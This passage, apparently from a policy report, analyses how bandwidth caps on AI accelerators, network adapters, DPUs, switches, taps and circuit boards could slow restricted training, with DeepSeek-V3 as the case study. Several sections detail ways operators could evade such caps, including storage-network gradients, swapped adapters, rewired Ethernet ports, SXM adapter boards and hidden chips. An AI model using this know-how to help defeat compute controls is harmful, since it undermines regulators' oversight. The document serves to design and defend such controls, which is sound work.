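Many AI servers have one 400 Gb/s adapter for each accelerator, which gives each chip 50 GB/s in each direction outside the capped links. A pod of 128 chips therefore has 128 × 50 = 6,400 GB/s, about 49 times the 131 GB/s that a pod needs for uncompressed gradients in the Llama 3.1 405B example. Three adapters would be enough for the whole pod, so an operator could remove the other 125 and still train at full speed.

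Scale-out bandwidth is increasing. Each accelerator in AMD's Helios rack has up to 300 GB/s in each direction, the same per-direction rate as the 2022 export threshold for all of a chip's connections combined.

### From the chip's memory to the cable

Gradients for another server leave the accelerator's memory over PCIe. On a Hopper chip the PCIe lanes carry 64 GB/s each way, so a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) adapter can use nearly four-fifths of that bandwidth.

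Modern adapters use RDMA (remote direct memory access) to bypass the host's memory. The sending adapter reads data directly from one accelerator's memory, and the receiving adapter writes it directly into the other's.

The accelerator can also start each transfer without the host. To start a transfer, a program writes a work request, a short record of what to send and where, and then notifies the adapter by writing to a register called the doorbell. Usually this program runs on the host and waits for a signal from the accelerator. With InfiniBand GPUDirect Async, the accelerator writes the request and notifies the adapter itself. DeepSeek's engineers use it to reduce delays, and in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* they urge chip makers to support it widely.

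A bandwidth limit in the host's software would therefore affect very little traffic during training. The host sets up the connections at the start, and its PCIe hardware may forward the packets, but its software doesn't have to handle them.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek's cluster had 256 servers with eight H800s each. The H800's reduced NVLink delivered about 160 of its nominal 200 GB/s each way. Each chip had its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand adapter, which delivered about 40 of its nominal 50 GB/s. NVLink was thus about four times as fast as the adapter, compared with nine times on an H100.

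Roughly one adapter per chip was already normal, although DeepSeek describes the eight adapters as compensation for the slower NVLink. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), a DeepSeek paper about an older cluster, lists nine adapters in NVIDIA's eight-chip A100 server. DeepSeek was using scale-out bandwidth that the export rule had left intact.

Each server also had a ninth adapter, a 400 Gb/s Ethernet card for the storage network. In a pod of 16 such servers, the storage adapters alone could carry 800 GB/s, six times what the Llama example needs. A rule that covered only the training adapters would leave the storage adapters uncapped, and an owner could use them to share gradients by saving the gradients as files that other servers then read.

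V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through eight of them, plus one more that all tokens share. V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel between servers and back in layer after layer.

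This created much more traffic than gradients alone. Each token's data consists of 7,168 values, which the chips sent out at one byte per value and returned at two. With up to four destination servers, 58 such layers, and a forward and a backward pass, that comes to about 10 MB per token. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, so each chip sent up to 15 GB/s on average, compared with about 1 GB/s for gradients in the Llama example.

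According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, communication would have taken about as long as computing if the chips had done one after the other. DeepSeek made several changes to live with this and with the slower NVLink:

- It avoided tensor parallelism, the splitting of each layer among several chips, because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. The model then had to fit in memory without that split. To save space, the engineers stored some intermediate results in 8-bit form and recomputed others when needed.
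- It let each token go to experts in at most four servers. The data crossed InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then distributed it to the right chips. If a token's eight experts are in eight different servers, this rule halves the InfiniBand traffic.
- It wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that computes on one batch of tokens while the data for another is in transit. The method hid most of the communication, but it required two copies of the model's parameters.
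- It reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks for moving data, about 15% of the chip.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. The full training, including later stages, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and test runs. In DeepSeek's own tests, the chat version performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

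The run is strong evidence that a cap of 200 GB/s on scale-up links doesn't prevent large-scale training if the adapters stay uncapped. How much the cap slowed the run is unknown, because nobody trained V3 on H100s for comparison. DeepSeek compared training on two InfiniBand network layouts, which processed 272.80 and 272.52 billion tokens per day, but both used the same chips. The chips reached 43.7% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, but this figure is also of little use for estimating the slowdown, because V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit form, which can run twice as fast.

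Even the 20 reserved processor blocks are only a rough measure of the performance lost to the cap. They handled InfiniBand traffic as well as NVLink traffic, so an H100 cluster running the same model would probably have needed some of them too. Overlapping communication with computing also helps on uncapped chips. But DeepSeek designed the model around its hardware, and a developer who relied on tensor parallelism would have lost more performance.

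DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The number of chips it could get seems to have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of their links did.

### When slower links stop mattering

DeepSeek has since published a formula for how much bandwidth a mixture-of-experts model can use. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), communication can hide completely behind computing if

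C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

where C is the chip's peak computing speed, B is its bandwidth, V_comp is the number of operations to perform and V_comm is the number of bytes to move. In the V4-Pro model, each expert performs 6hd operations on a token and requires 3h bytes of communication, where h is the number of values per token and d is the inner width of the expert. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte. Each GB/s of bandwidth is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and more bandwidth than that brings little benefit.

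The H800's 200 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth would be enough for about 1,230 trillion operations per second, which is more than the chip's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion but less than its 8-bit peak of twice that. By this measure, a model like V4-Pro would use only part of the bandwidth NVIDIA removed. A single 400 Gb/s adapter would be enough for about 307 trillion, so models still need ways to reduce traffic between servers, such as V3's limit of four servers per token.

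The formula assumes perfect overlap at peak speed. DeepSeek also tested the method on real chips, but mainly for inference, where it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software without this overlap.

### The detour through PCIe

An owner can also route traffic over PCIe and the host processor instead of the direct links between chips, a detour that O'Gara and colleagues warn of. This slows traffic that would normally use NVLink, because a Hopper chip's PCIe connection is about one-seventh as fast as full NVLink and about one-third as fast as the H800's reduced NVLink. Gradients bound for another server usually leave over PCIe anyway, so they lose no speed.

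The older cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, shows that the host route can work at large scale. High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek later emerged, built it in 2021 with 10,000 A100s on PCIe cards, eight to a server. At first these cards had no NVLink connections, and each server had a single 200 Gb/s adapter for both training and storage. The host processors added up the gradients while the accelerators kept computing. An and colleagues report that their software, HFReduce, outperformed NVIDIA's standard communication library on this hardware.

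A 128-chip group in that cluster had 16 adapters with a combined bandwidth of 400 GB/s each way. This is still three times what the Llama example needs, although each chip's share was only about 3 GB/s.

An and colleagues report that their chips reach 83% of the performance of those in NVIDIA's A100 servers, at 60% of the price per server. The 83% comes from a matrix-multiplication benchmark that measures each chip's arithmetic, not its communication, so the 17% gap can't be attributed to sending traffic through the host. The cluster was also designed mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters. When large language models arrived, its engineers added NVLink bridges between pairs of cards, so the route through the host was evidently too slow for some of that work.

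The longer PCIe delays that O'Gara and colleagues suggest as a deterrent could do more harm to inference than to gradient exchange if a service spreads a mixture-of-experts model over several servers. In a simplified estimate for V3, DeepSeek assumes 61 layers that each send data to the experts and back, so every output token requires 122 transfers in sequence. An extra 100 microseconds per transfer would add about 12 milliseconds to each token, which ideally takes 15 milliseconds.

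### Counting PCIe in the cap

One way to cover this exit is to change the rule so that a single limit applies to the combined bandwidth of all a chip's connections. On a plain reading, the 2022 export rule already set such a limit, but its threshold was high enough to leave the H800's PCIe connection at full speed.

A combined limit stops a maker from avoiding the cap by moving traffic from NVLink to PCIe or Ethernet. Traffic could still leave through PCIe, because the maker can divide the total as it likes and would normally keep PCIe. To slow gradient synchronisation in the Llama example, the total would have to be below about 2 GB/s per chip, counting both directions.

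Such a low total would also ruin inference inside the pod, where the chips need fast links to share one model. The rule therefore needs two limits, a high one for links inside the pod and a very low one for PCIe and any other connection that leads out of it. Honest users would keep their fast internal links, and how much the rule hindered them would depend on how low the second limit is.

### Narrowing PCIe

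A limit on the accelerator's PCIe connection covers every adapter behind it, so the owner gains nothing by installing faster adapters or using the storage network instead. The table compares the bandwidth that different arrangements would leave for a pod of 128 chips.

| Connection left open | Per chip, each way | Per pod, each way | Compared with 131 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth per chip (Helios) | 300 GB/s | 38,400 GB/s | 293 times |
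| One 400 Gb/s adapter per chip | 50 GB/s | 6,400 GB/s | 49 times |
| One 400 Gb/s storage adapter per eight chips | 6.25 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 6 times |
| One PCIe 5.0 lane per chip | about 4 GB/s | about 500 GB/s | 4 times |
| One 200 Gb/s adapter per eight chips (Fire-Flyer 2) | 3.1 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 3 times |
| One PCIe lane per chip at the lowest rate | 0.25 GB/s | 32 GB/s | one-quarter |

Cutting PCIe from 16 lanes to one therefore leaves four times the bandwidth needed for uncompressed gradients. Only the limit in the last row slows ordinary training. Even at that limit, one chip could send a 2 GB update like Covenant's in eight seconds, so a pod cap also needs packet pacing.

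For honest users, a narrow PCIe link slows model loading and the copying of conversation caches from the host's memory. DeepSeek's engineers report that this copying can use tens of GB/s and saturate PCIe.

Slower conversation storage matters less with newer models, because their caches are smaller. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. A 10,000-token conversation with V3 is about 0.7 GB, which takes 11 milliseconds to copy at 64 GB/s and 2.8 seconds at 0.25 GB/s. Most users would accept waiting a few seconds, but a busy server has to copy many conversations over the same connection. For texts of a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a cache about 2% as large as that of a common older design.

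A cap would most affect operators whose models span several servers. DeepSeek's 2024 system for serving V3 used at least 32 chips in four servers to read prompts and 320 chips in 40 servers to write answers. The model's experts exchanged data over InfiniBand, as in training. DeepSeek's engineers calculate that 400 Gb/s adapters would allow each user at most 67 tokens per second under ideal conditions. That limit falls in proportion to bandwidth, so a single PCIe 5.0 lane would allow about five tokens per second, and a lane at the lowest PCIe speed would take nearly three seconds per token.

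Operators could avoid most of this slowdown by serving the model within one rack-scale NVLink network. For a 72-chip rack with 900 GB/s per chip, the same calculation gives a theoretical maximum of about 1,200 tokens per second, and the experts' traffic doesn't cross PCIe. A PCIe limit would therefore mainly burden owners of eight-chip servers, who would have to use smaller models or accept much slower service.

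### Ethernet ports on the chip

A maker can also put the network ports for cluster traffic on the accelerator instead of using separate adapters. The limiter would then be in the same chip as the ports, so an owner couldn't swap in an uncapped adapter. DeepSeek's engineers recommend a similar change for commercial reasons. Moving the adapter into the accelerator's package would reduce delays and leave PCIe free for other traffic. A limit on PCIe alone would miss the cluster traffic in such a chip, so the maker would have to limit the network ports too.

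Intel's Gaudi accelerators already have network ports on the chip. The regular Gaudi 2 has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 Gb/s, with built-in RDMA. In a standard eight-chip server, 21 of them connect to the other seven chips, which gives each pair three links, according to Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification*. The remaining three ports connect to other servers and together carry 37.5 GB/s each way per chip. For a pod of 128 chips, the total is 4,800 GB/s, or 37 times what the Llama example needs.

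The China version of Gaudi 2 has 42 pairs of SerDes arranged as 21 ports of 100 Gb/s, according to Intel's *Gaudi2 Datasheet HL225B*. The regular version has 24 ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Launches Cut-Down AI Accelerator Gaudi 2 for Chinese Market*. TechNode (2023) reported the launch in July 2023 and described the product as customised to meet regulatory requirements.

The three missing ports match the three that normally lead out of the server. If Intel removed those, the eight chips in a server kept their full internal bandwidth and lost only their built-in connection to other servers. That arrangement would be very close to the fixed set that Kulp and his colleagues at RAND proposed. Tom's Hardware describes the remaining ports as scale-up connections, which supports the idea that Intel removed the outward ones. But the datasheet still advertises the chip's Ethernet for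 scaling out, and Intel may just have wanted to get below 600 GB/s.

All the ports use ordinary Ethernet, so removing some does not limit where the rest can connect. If the chip's software allows it, a board maker could connect each pair of chips with two links instead of three and use the seven ports this frees on each chip to reach other servers. Each chip would then have 87.5 GB/s of bandwidth to other servers, more than twice as much as the regular version. Preventing this requires restricting individual ports, for example by having each one accept only a neighbour that proves its identity with a cryptographic key.

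An operator loses little by closing the outward ports if the model fits in one server. Eight Gaudi 2 chips have 768 GB of memory, enough for V3's 671 GB of weights at one byte per parameter, with some room for conversations. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the operator would have to store its weights at lower precision.

Even with all its outward Ethernet ports closed, a Gaudi chip still has a PCIe connection to the host, and the owner can put an ordinary network adapter in the same server. A chip with its own network ports therefore still needs a PCIe limit. The Ethernet ports make that limit less disruptive because they can carry traffic between the chips of a larger pod, leaving PCIe to carry mainly models, prompts and answers.

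The China version of Gaudi 2 had the same computing performance as the regular one, so Intel could no longer sell it there after the export rules changed in November 2023, as Tom's Hardware later reported. For the next generation, Gaudi 3, Intel planned to cut computing performance instead. TechNode (2024) reported that the Chinese versions would perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 92% less than the regular version's 1,835 trillion. The regular Gaudi 3 again has 24 ports, now at 200 Gb/s each, and Intel assigns 21 of them to scale-up traffic. The other three can carry 75 GB/s each way, 50% more than a 400 Gb/s adapter.

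## Can the network adapter itself be the limiter?

A network adapter can limit traffic to almost any rate and, unlike a limiter on the accelerator, can be added to servers that are already running. But the owner can get around the limit by buying another adapter. The same limiter is harder to avoid if it sits on the cable that leaves a pod, but somebody then has to keep checking the cables.

### What ordinary adapters can do

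The crudest limit is the port's speed. Before an Ethernet port carries data, the devices at each end of the cable agree on a speed that both support. A 400 Gb/s adapter usually supports slower speeds too, often down to 10 Gb/s, but that is still 10,000 times a 1 Mb/s cap.

The slowest Ethernet still in common use runs at 10 Mb/s. If a port physically supports nothing faster, the owner has no setting to change. Such a port would be at the top of the 1 to 10 Mb/s range that Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider reasonable for a cap. Uploading one of Covenant's 2 GB updates from the pod would take 27 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes of computing that produces it. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about eight hours, so the protection would again depend on slow downloads.

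Adapters can go lower by pacing packets. They already pace individual flows (the packets of one connection), mainly to avoid overloading the network. To cap total bandwidth, the limiter has to count everything that leaves the adapter, because an owner limited to 1 Mb/s per flow can still send 1 Gb/s by opening 1,000 flows.

On an ordinary adapter, the host's administrator controls the rate limits. In *ConnectX-7 Inter-Spark Link Capped at ~13 Gbps (Expected 200 Gbps)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user investigates a slow link between two small computers. The user checks the adapter's rate limits with a command on the host and finds them all set to "unlimited". The same command can set or remove a limit.

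### Moving the controls off the host

On a DPU, the limiter can run on the card's own processors instead of the host's. The BlueField-3 card tested in Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* has 16 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and two network ports.

A small switch on the DPU looks up a rule for each outgoing packet before sending it to the cable. Software on the DPU's own cores writes the rules, and one rule can send all outgoing traffic through a token bucket. The token bucket also limits RDMA transfers, which a limiter in the host's software would miss.

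Commercial products already put network policy on these cores. NVIDIA offers routing software that runs on the BlueField's processors, and it documents "zero trust" deployments in which the host cannot administer the DPU. AMD describes a "bump in the wire" mode for its Salina DPU, in which the card works as a separate device in line with the network cable and takes only power from the server's PCIe slot. The host needs no driver for the card, and administrators manage it over the network.

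Cloud companies use this separation to protect their networks from customers who rent whole servers. To enforce a bandwidth cap, a regulator would need to control the DPU's passwords and updates, even though the card is in the cloud company's own building.

The DPU's operating mode also needs to be locked, because a limiter that runs on the DPU's cores has no effect in "NIC mode". In that mode, which Amodo used for some of its tests, the BlueField-3 behaves like an ordinary adapter and the host handles the packets.

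### The prototype for server trays

In 2026 Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each server tray. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who were working on their software version at the same time, call Amodo's work a success and say it supports the case for such limits. They give no speeds for the prototype and describe no attempts to attack it. It is therefore evidence that DPUs can enforce a limit when the operator cooperates, but it doesn't show how well they would resist a hostile operator.

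Amodo seems to regard this as a general weakness. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's review ranks testing by attackers among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid plans an 18-month project in which some teams build verification systems and others try to break them. One of the project's targets is to detect network traffic above an approved threshold.

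A limit on each tray suits a rack such as the NVL72, whose internal traffic stays on NVLink. But the limits add up, as they do with limits on single chips. At 1 Mb/s per tray, the rack's 18 trays can send 18 Mb/s, enough for a 2 GB update in 15 minutes. If the whole rack is limited to 1 Mb/s, an equal split gives each tray about 7 KB/s, and the operator has to spread the outgoing answers evenly across them.

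### One limiter for the whole pod

A single device at the pod's exit counts the servers' combined external traffic without affecting the traffic between them. AMD describes a suitable device, a box with several DPUs that serves a group of servers. The network redirects the group's traffic through the box. AMD recommends it where bandwidth and delay matter less, as they do at a capped exit.

An Ethernet switch can do the same job. If all the pod's adapters connect to one switch, the limit can apply only to ports that lead out of the pod. The switch in Cisco's design for a Lenovo AI system has 64 ports of 400 Gb/s. Seven eight-chip servers with one adapter per chip would use 56 ports and leave eight for other connections. A 128-chip pod would need a larger switch or several joined together. Many clusters connect each server's eight adapters to eight different switches. An operator would have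 to rewire these clusters before a switch could serve as a pod's boundary.

When the switch sends at 1 Mb/s, one megabyte of queued data delays any answer behind it by eight seconds. A short queue that drops excess packets works better for ordinary internet traffic, because the sender detects the losses and slows down.

Counting bytes is easy even for fast switches, because a bandwidth cap needs only the length of each packet and the port it uses. A firewall is more demanding because it has to examine packets to determine which to allow. Tech Field Day reports that Cisco's "Smart Switches" cannot keep up when they act as firewalls for servers with 400 and 800 Gb/s links, so Cisco is moving the firewall to a DPU in the server.

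InfiniBand is less suitable for the exit, since its slowest standard link carries 2 Gb/s. But an operator can keep each pod's InfiniBand network separate, with no cable to any other pod, and send users' requests through a limited Ethernet connection.

Some pods need no scale-out network. Cisco's guide calls the adapters for the compute network "optional" if the servers only run inference, but recommends at least 200 Gb/s per GPU for training. The guide covers servers with four relatively small GPUs, so it is weak evidence about the largest models. If a model fits in one server or rack, the operator could remove these adapters, leaving only the front-end connection to limit.

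*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests replacing the fast cables between racks with connections at internet speeds, such as 100 MB/s. That is more than seven times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart allow for compressed training in a 128-chip pod, so cutting the cables altogether is safer, and it is no harder.

Lucid Computing would add a router that sends each request to a random pod. Pods could receive data only through this router, so a message for one particular pod among 100 would take about 100 attempts to arrive. This would badly slow a model split between pods, because each part has to send its results to the next. The router would give little protection against DiLoCo, because every pod needs the same averaged update and it hardly matters which pod gets it first.

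### A limit that opens to load models

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a way to load models through a capped connection, using network equipment with a physical control that changes it between a slow and a fast setting. Cameras and visiting inspectors can see the control's position. Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits of this general kind "likely implementable with minor modifications to existing technology" if inspectors have physical access.

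Suppose the slow setting is 1 Mb/s and the fast one 400 Gb/s, and the operator may use the fast setting for one minute every 48 hours. Llama 3.1 405B then loads in 16 seconds instead of 75 days. But 3 TB can also leave the pod in that minute, about 139 times the 21.6 GB that can leave in 48 hours at the slow setting.

Pods could use the minute to exchange complete copies of their weights. At the pace of Meta's Llama run, each pod would compute about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo experiments, so an ordinary DiLoCo run would probably perform worse. Other methods may work with such infrequent exchanges. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* cites a paper in which developers trained specialised models separately for about 10,000 H100-hours each, then merged them with good results. A 128-chip pod takes a little over three days to accumulate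 that many hours, so an opening every two days would be frequent enough.

The fast setting should therefore open only the inbound direction. This is practical because long-distance optical links commonly use a separate fibre for each direction.

Fast inbound traffic still lets a developer load newly trained weights every two days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest placing the model on a server that the inspecting side trusts and checking that it is an approved model before sending it to the pod. A DPU could help confirm that the pod receives the same data. Amodo's BlueField-3 computed hashes, short fingerprints of the data, at up to 162 Gb/s. Amodo rejected it for monitoring 400 Gb/s links, but at 162 Gb/s it could check the 812 GB of Llama's weights in 40 seconds. The drawback is that the operator has to register every new version of its model.

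Whether such a limit is permanent depends on who can move the control. If the owner can move it at any time and a camera records this, the owner can lift the cap and the inspectors find out afterwards. If an inspector holds the key, the owner cannot lift the cap alone. A control that opens only the inbound direction comes closest to being permanent, because the outbound cap always stays in place.

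### Network taps as limiters

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that someone else can examine it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data for any hash.

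An active network tap could also enforce a cap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya distinguishes passive taps, which split off part of the light in an optical fibre, from active taps, which receive the signal and send it on. A passive tap cannot slow traffic, but an active tap already handles every packet. Cankaya suggests using active taps to change the timing of packets and clean up their headers, so that nobody can hide messages in either. Adding a token bucket, which limits the data rate, would be a small change to such a device.

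If the tap is at the edge of the data centre, it can cap traffic to other sites but not traffic between two pods in the same building. Capping the traffic in and out of each pod requires a device at that pod's edge.

A passive tap, such as an optical splitter, placed behind the limiter lets the owner and the regulator each check it by counting the bytes that leave. Neither has to trust the limiter's maker, and counting encrypted traffic does not expose its content. Lucid Computing suggests that two rival parties could also install two devices in series, one made by each side. The connection is then only as fast as the slower device, so one compromised device cannot lift the cap.

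Hidden messages are less of a problem for a cap than for a system that checks content. If the limiter counts whole packets, data hidden in the headers counts toward the cap like any other data. An owner could still send information through the timing of packets. But at 1 Mb/s an Ethernet link carries at most about 1,500 packets per second, so encoding ten bits in the timing of each packet would add only about 15 kb/s.

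### If the owner adds or swaps an adapter

Network adapters are general-purpose goods, and accelerators work with many different models. Juniper tested adapters from Broadcom and AMD in the same design for a cluster of AMD accelerators. A new adapter costs a tiny fraction of what an accelerator does and takes minutes to install.

A pod needs only one uncapped adapter to get around the cap, since a single 400 Gb/s adapter can send a 2 GB update in 0.04 seconds. The owner could connect it briefly between inspections and then remove it.

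A server maker could solder the capped adapter to the circuit board. The owner could not simply pull it out, but could still add a second adapter in any free slot. Soldering would also make repairs more expensive, because a failed adapter may require replacing the whole board. It would not limit servers already sold.

Another defence is an accelerator that refuses to exchange data with any adapter that can't prove its identity with a cryptographic key. The PCIe standard already has optional features for identifying devices and encrypting the traffic between them. But the accelerator also exchanges data with the host, and any adapter in the server can read data from the host's memory. To prevent this bypass, the accelerator would have to send everything through the approved DPU, even data meant for its own host. Much existing inference software would then need changes. The scheme also needs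 new chips, or at least new firmware, and somebody has to issue a key for every replacement adapter. Customers would lose much of their choice between adapter makers.

Inspection requires no new chips or boards, but it does require ongoing work and access to the data centre. Lucid Computing proposes cameras, random visits, purpose-built enclosures and measures against wireless equipment. Operators may object that the visits could expose trade secrets.

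Inspectors have much less to check if the limiter is outside the server. When every cable from a locked pod leads into one limiter, the owner can't bypass it by replacing an adapter inside the pod, and would need another cable or a radio link to the outside. Cankaya makes a similar point about taps, arguing that the physical location of a wire gives better assurance than the addresses in the packets it carries. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden wireless parts, but they could watch a few cables per pod instead of every slot in every server.

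### Fitting it to servers already in use

The main advantage of an adapter or an external limiter is that it can cap accelerators operators already own, without changing the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a simple software limiter in a couple of person-weeks with no new equipment, although the operator could easily fake it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that governments could implement bandwidth limiters securely with a year's notice.

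The post is less clear about how low the limit should be. Its table lists 100 Kb/s, but its text gives 100 KB/s, which is eight times as much and close to Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s. The estimate is based on Google, which processed 480 trillion tokens a month with computing power equal to about three million H100s. For a rack equal to 100 H100s, that is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, per second. This is an average over all of Google's chips, including those busy with other work. A rack serving users at full speed can need far more, so 100 KB/s is probably too low for the newest racks.

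Cankaya's cost estimates for taps are a rough guide to what limiters would cost. Taps on the links between a data centre and the outside would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and optical taps on the internal links about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside links and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. A data centre would need more pod limiters than edge taps, but the limiters could use slower, cheaper parts than the internal taps, which have to keep up with the internal network.

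The short copper cables inside a rack are much harder to retrofit. A device on such a cable has to receive and rebuild a very fast electrical signal, and Cankaya expects that preparing to manufacture one would take at least a year. A retrofit can therefore cap Ethernet and InfiniBand connections, but the NVLink network inside a rack has to stay as it is.

The operator's software has to change too. Lucid Computing wants pods to only run the model. When the model's output calls for a web search or for running a program, a computer outside the pod does the work and returns the result as a new request. Lucid expects modest changes for ordinary text services but much more disruption for researchers who install software or debug programs directly on the machines.

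Operators have their own reason to accept part of this, because a low outbound limit also makes it hard for a thief to copy a model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include such limits. But a company can change a limit it installed to prevent theft, so a regulator would still need separate control.

A retrofit also reaches only the servers that inspectors know about. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a developer who hides 5% of its chips in secret data centres. The hidden chips could compute the weight updates for reinforcement learning while the capped servers generate the attempts the model learns from. Even at 100 KB/s, the developer could send a new 3 GB model to each capped server about every eight hours.

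## Can the circuit board or the enclosure fix the limit?

If a circuit board leaves out a connection, software can't add it back, but the limit lasts only while the accelerator stays on that board. Many accelerators are plug-in modules, so an owner can move them to a board with more connections. A sealed enclosure can make such a move detectable, or destroy the accelerator when someone tries it. Companies sell such enclosures for small security devices, but versions for accelerators are still proposals and prototypes.

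### What a board decides

A board carries signals along copper tracks, and each lane needs four because high-speed links use a pair for each direction. If the designer leaves out a lane's tracks, that lane can't carry a signal, just as when the chip's package lacks the wiring. An owner can't realistically add the tracks later, because a loose wire would badly distort a signal of 50 billion symbols per second.

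The *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* gives an idea of how many connections a board can leave out. Published by the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open hardware designs, it describes a 102 by 170 millimetre module that carries an accelerator and plugs into a larger baseboard. Each module has up to seven links to other modules, with up to 16 lanes each, and one or two 16-lane links to the host.

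The baseboard determines where those links lead. Meta's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* shows two baseboards for eight modules. One uses six links per module, and the other uses seven, enough to connect every module directly to every other. Another layout in the specification adds four outward connections to the seven internal ones. Leaving those four off the board would close that route out of the server without slowing the links inside it.

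The Open Compute Project's *New Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI) Sub-Project to Launch* outlines a design in which PCIe traffic takes a different route, through a separate PCIe switch board that connects the baseboard to the hosts and to the devices for scaling out. The board's designer decides how many lanes reach each network adapter and whether there are spare slots, but even a single lane carries far more bandwidth than a pod cap would allow.

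A board helps a pod cap mainly by controlling where data can go. The designer can route every outward path through one limiter, solder the limiter down, and leave out spare slots and USB sockets. The owner then can't bypass the limiter by plugging in another adapter, and has to alter or replace the board.

### NVIDIA's mining cards

NVIDIA has sold products whose bandwidth it limited on the circuit board. In 2021 it released the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card with a cut-down version of the A100's chip. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a teardown by an owner called niconiconi, describes a circuit board almost identical to that of the 40 GB A100 card, but with many parts missing. NVIDIA had left off small components that 12 of the 16 PCIe lanes need. The board had the contacts for NVLink but none of the components that connect to them.

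The chip still reported support for 16 lanes, although it was running on four. A separate restriction held each lane to the slowest PCIe speed, but niconiconi could not tell whether a fuse, other hardware or firmware was responsible. The missing components cut bandwidth by a factor of four and the lower speed cut it by a factor of eight, which together reduced it from the A100's 31.5 GB/s each way to a nominal 1 GB/s. The card delivered 0.85 GB/s.

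niconiconi did not try to restore the lanes but mentions reported successes with other mining cards, while a reviewer's attempt on the CMP 50HX failed, according to Connatser, in *Crypto Mining Version of RTX 2080 Ti Crippled By PCIe Lanes*. These are anecdotes about a few cards, but they suggest that leaving off components is a weak limit if the copper tracks are still there. It is cheap for the maker, who can use the same board for both products. A board without the tracks would cost more to design and be much harder to undo.

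The speed restriction protected the card better. With all 16 lanes restored, the card would still reach only 4 GB/s, which niconiconi considered too little to be worth the trouble.

A pod of 128 accelerators, each limited to the card's 0.85 GB/s, could still send 109 GB/s in total, about five-sixths of what it needed for uncompressed gradients in the Llama 3.1 405B example.

### Moving the accelerator to another board

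Screws and two connectors hold an Open Compute module to its baseboard. The specification requires a force of at least 31 newtons to pull each connector apart, roughly the weight of three kilograms. It also includes the pinout, which lists the signal each contact carries. Any company that can make fast circuit boards therefore has the information it needs to design a baseboard with more connections.

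NVIDIA's plug-in modules use its own format, SXM, whose pinout it keeps confidential. In *S.X.M/specifications*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone who asks for documentation learns that only server manufacturers can use the format. The next reply is "tell that to the Chinese…", apparently meaning that others in China use it anyway.

Adapter makers have evidently managed without public documentation. The pinout of SXM2, an old version of the socket, was still confidential in mid-2025, when bbenchoff worked it out from an adapter board sold in China (*Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, 2025). *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop* describes how a hobbyist, Oscar Molnar, bought a used V100 module for about $250 and put it in a desktop computer with such an adapter. Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs* reports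 that an H100 adapter was listed on a Chinese marketplace. A listing doesn't prove that the adapter works well, but secrecy alone clearly doesn't keep modules on their original boards.

These adapters connect a module through PCIe, which is enough to defeat a pod cap. A replacement board with NVLink would be much harder to make, because it would need 36 very fast lanes for each Hopper chip and, in the usual layout, NVIDIA's switch chips.

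Large server manufacturers could build replacement boards in volume. Inspur and H3C, two Chinese server makers, are among the contributors to the Open Compute specification, so the Chinese government could find the expertise domestically. In the earlier example of 10,000 servers, one unrestricted board for each of the 625 pods might be enough, which would be a small order for such a company.

A maker can strengthen the limit by building it into the module's own board, between the accelerator and the connectors. Replacing the baseboard then would not remove the limit, and the owner would have to unsolder the accelerator's package and mount it on a new module. Alternatively, the maker can solder the accelerators directly to the baseboard, but then one failed chip may mean repairing or replacing a board that holds eight accelerators.

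### Seals and self-destruction

An enclosure around the server makes all these changes harder, because the owner has to open it before touching a board. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes enclosures that show signs of tampering from enclosures that respond to it.

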